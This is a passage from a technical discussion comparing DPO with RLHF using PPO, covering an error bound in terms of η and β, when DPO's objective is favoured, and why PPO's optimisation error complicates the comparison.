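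With η = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.0125. This bound scales with the square of the error, so halving η cuts it by a factor of four. The requirement covers all responses that either policy might produce, so coverage matters more than a low average loss. The bound also weakens as β shrinks, because a small β turns small reward errors into large changes in probability.

This gives DPO a good theoretical case when the policy class is large, labellers sometimes disagree, and the compared responses resemble what the trained policy will write. RLHF then gains little from its separate reward model, and it can do worse than DPO if that model is weaker than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues as evidence that a weaker reward model hurts RLHF. But DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward in that experiment, so a weak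 reward model cannot fully explain the result.

Comparing DPO with an exact RLHF optimum also makes RLHF look better than it is in practice, because PPO has to maximise a non-concave objective with noisy gradients and has no general guarantee of reaching the best policy in its class. Developers choosing between the methods therefore have to weigh the error in DPO's objective against PPO's error in optimising its own, and no theorem yet compares these errors for neural policies.
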